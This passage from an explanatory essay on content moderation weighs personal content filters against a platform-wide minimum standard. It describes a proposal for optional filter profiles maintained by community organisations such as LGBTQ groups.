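But hiding the joke from a gay user doesn't stop his classmates from reading it, sharing it and repeating it to him at school. If a post gives his address or calls for an attack on him, hiding it from him could leave him less safe, because he wouldn't know about it. A personal filter also can't restore a post that the platform has removed, so it wouldn't have helped the author of the Arabic post.

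*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* acknowledges that personal filters can shift the work of moderation onto the people harmed by abuse. It proposes that the platform keep enforcing a common minimum standard and use personal filters only for posts that depend heavily on context. Users could also subscribe to a profile maintained by a civil society organisation or community advocate instead of training their own. A profile from an LGBTQ organisation would apply one view from within the target group, but only for people who chose it. The platform would still have to decide whether the joke breaks its minimum standard, and a target-group flag could inform that decision.
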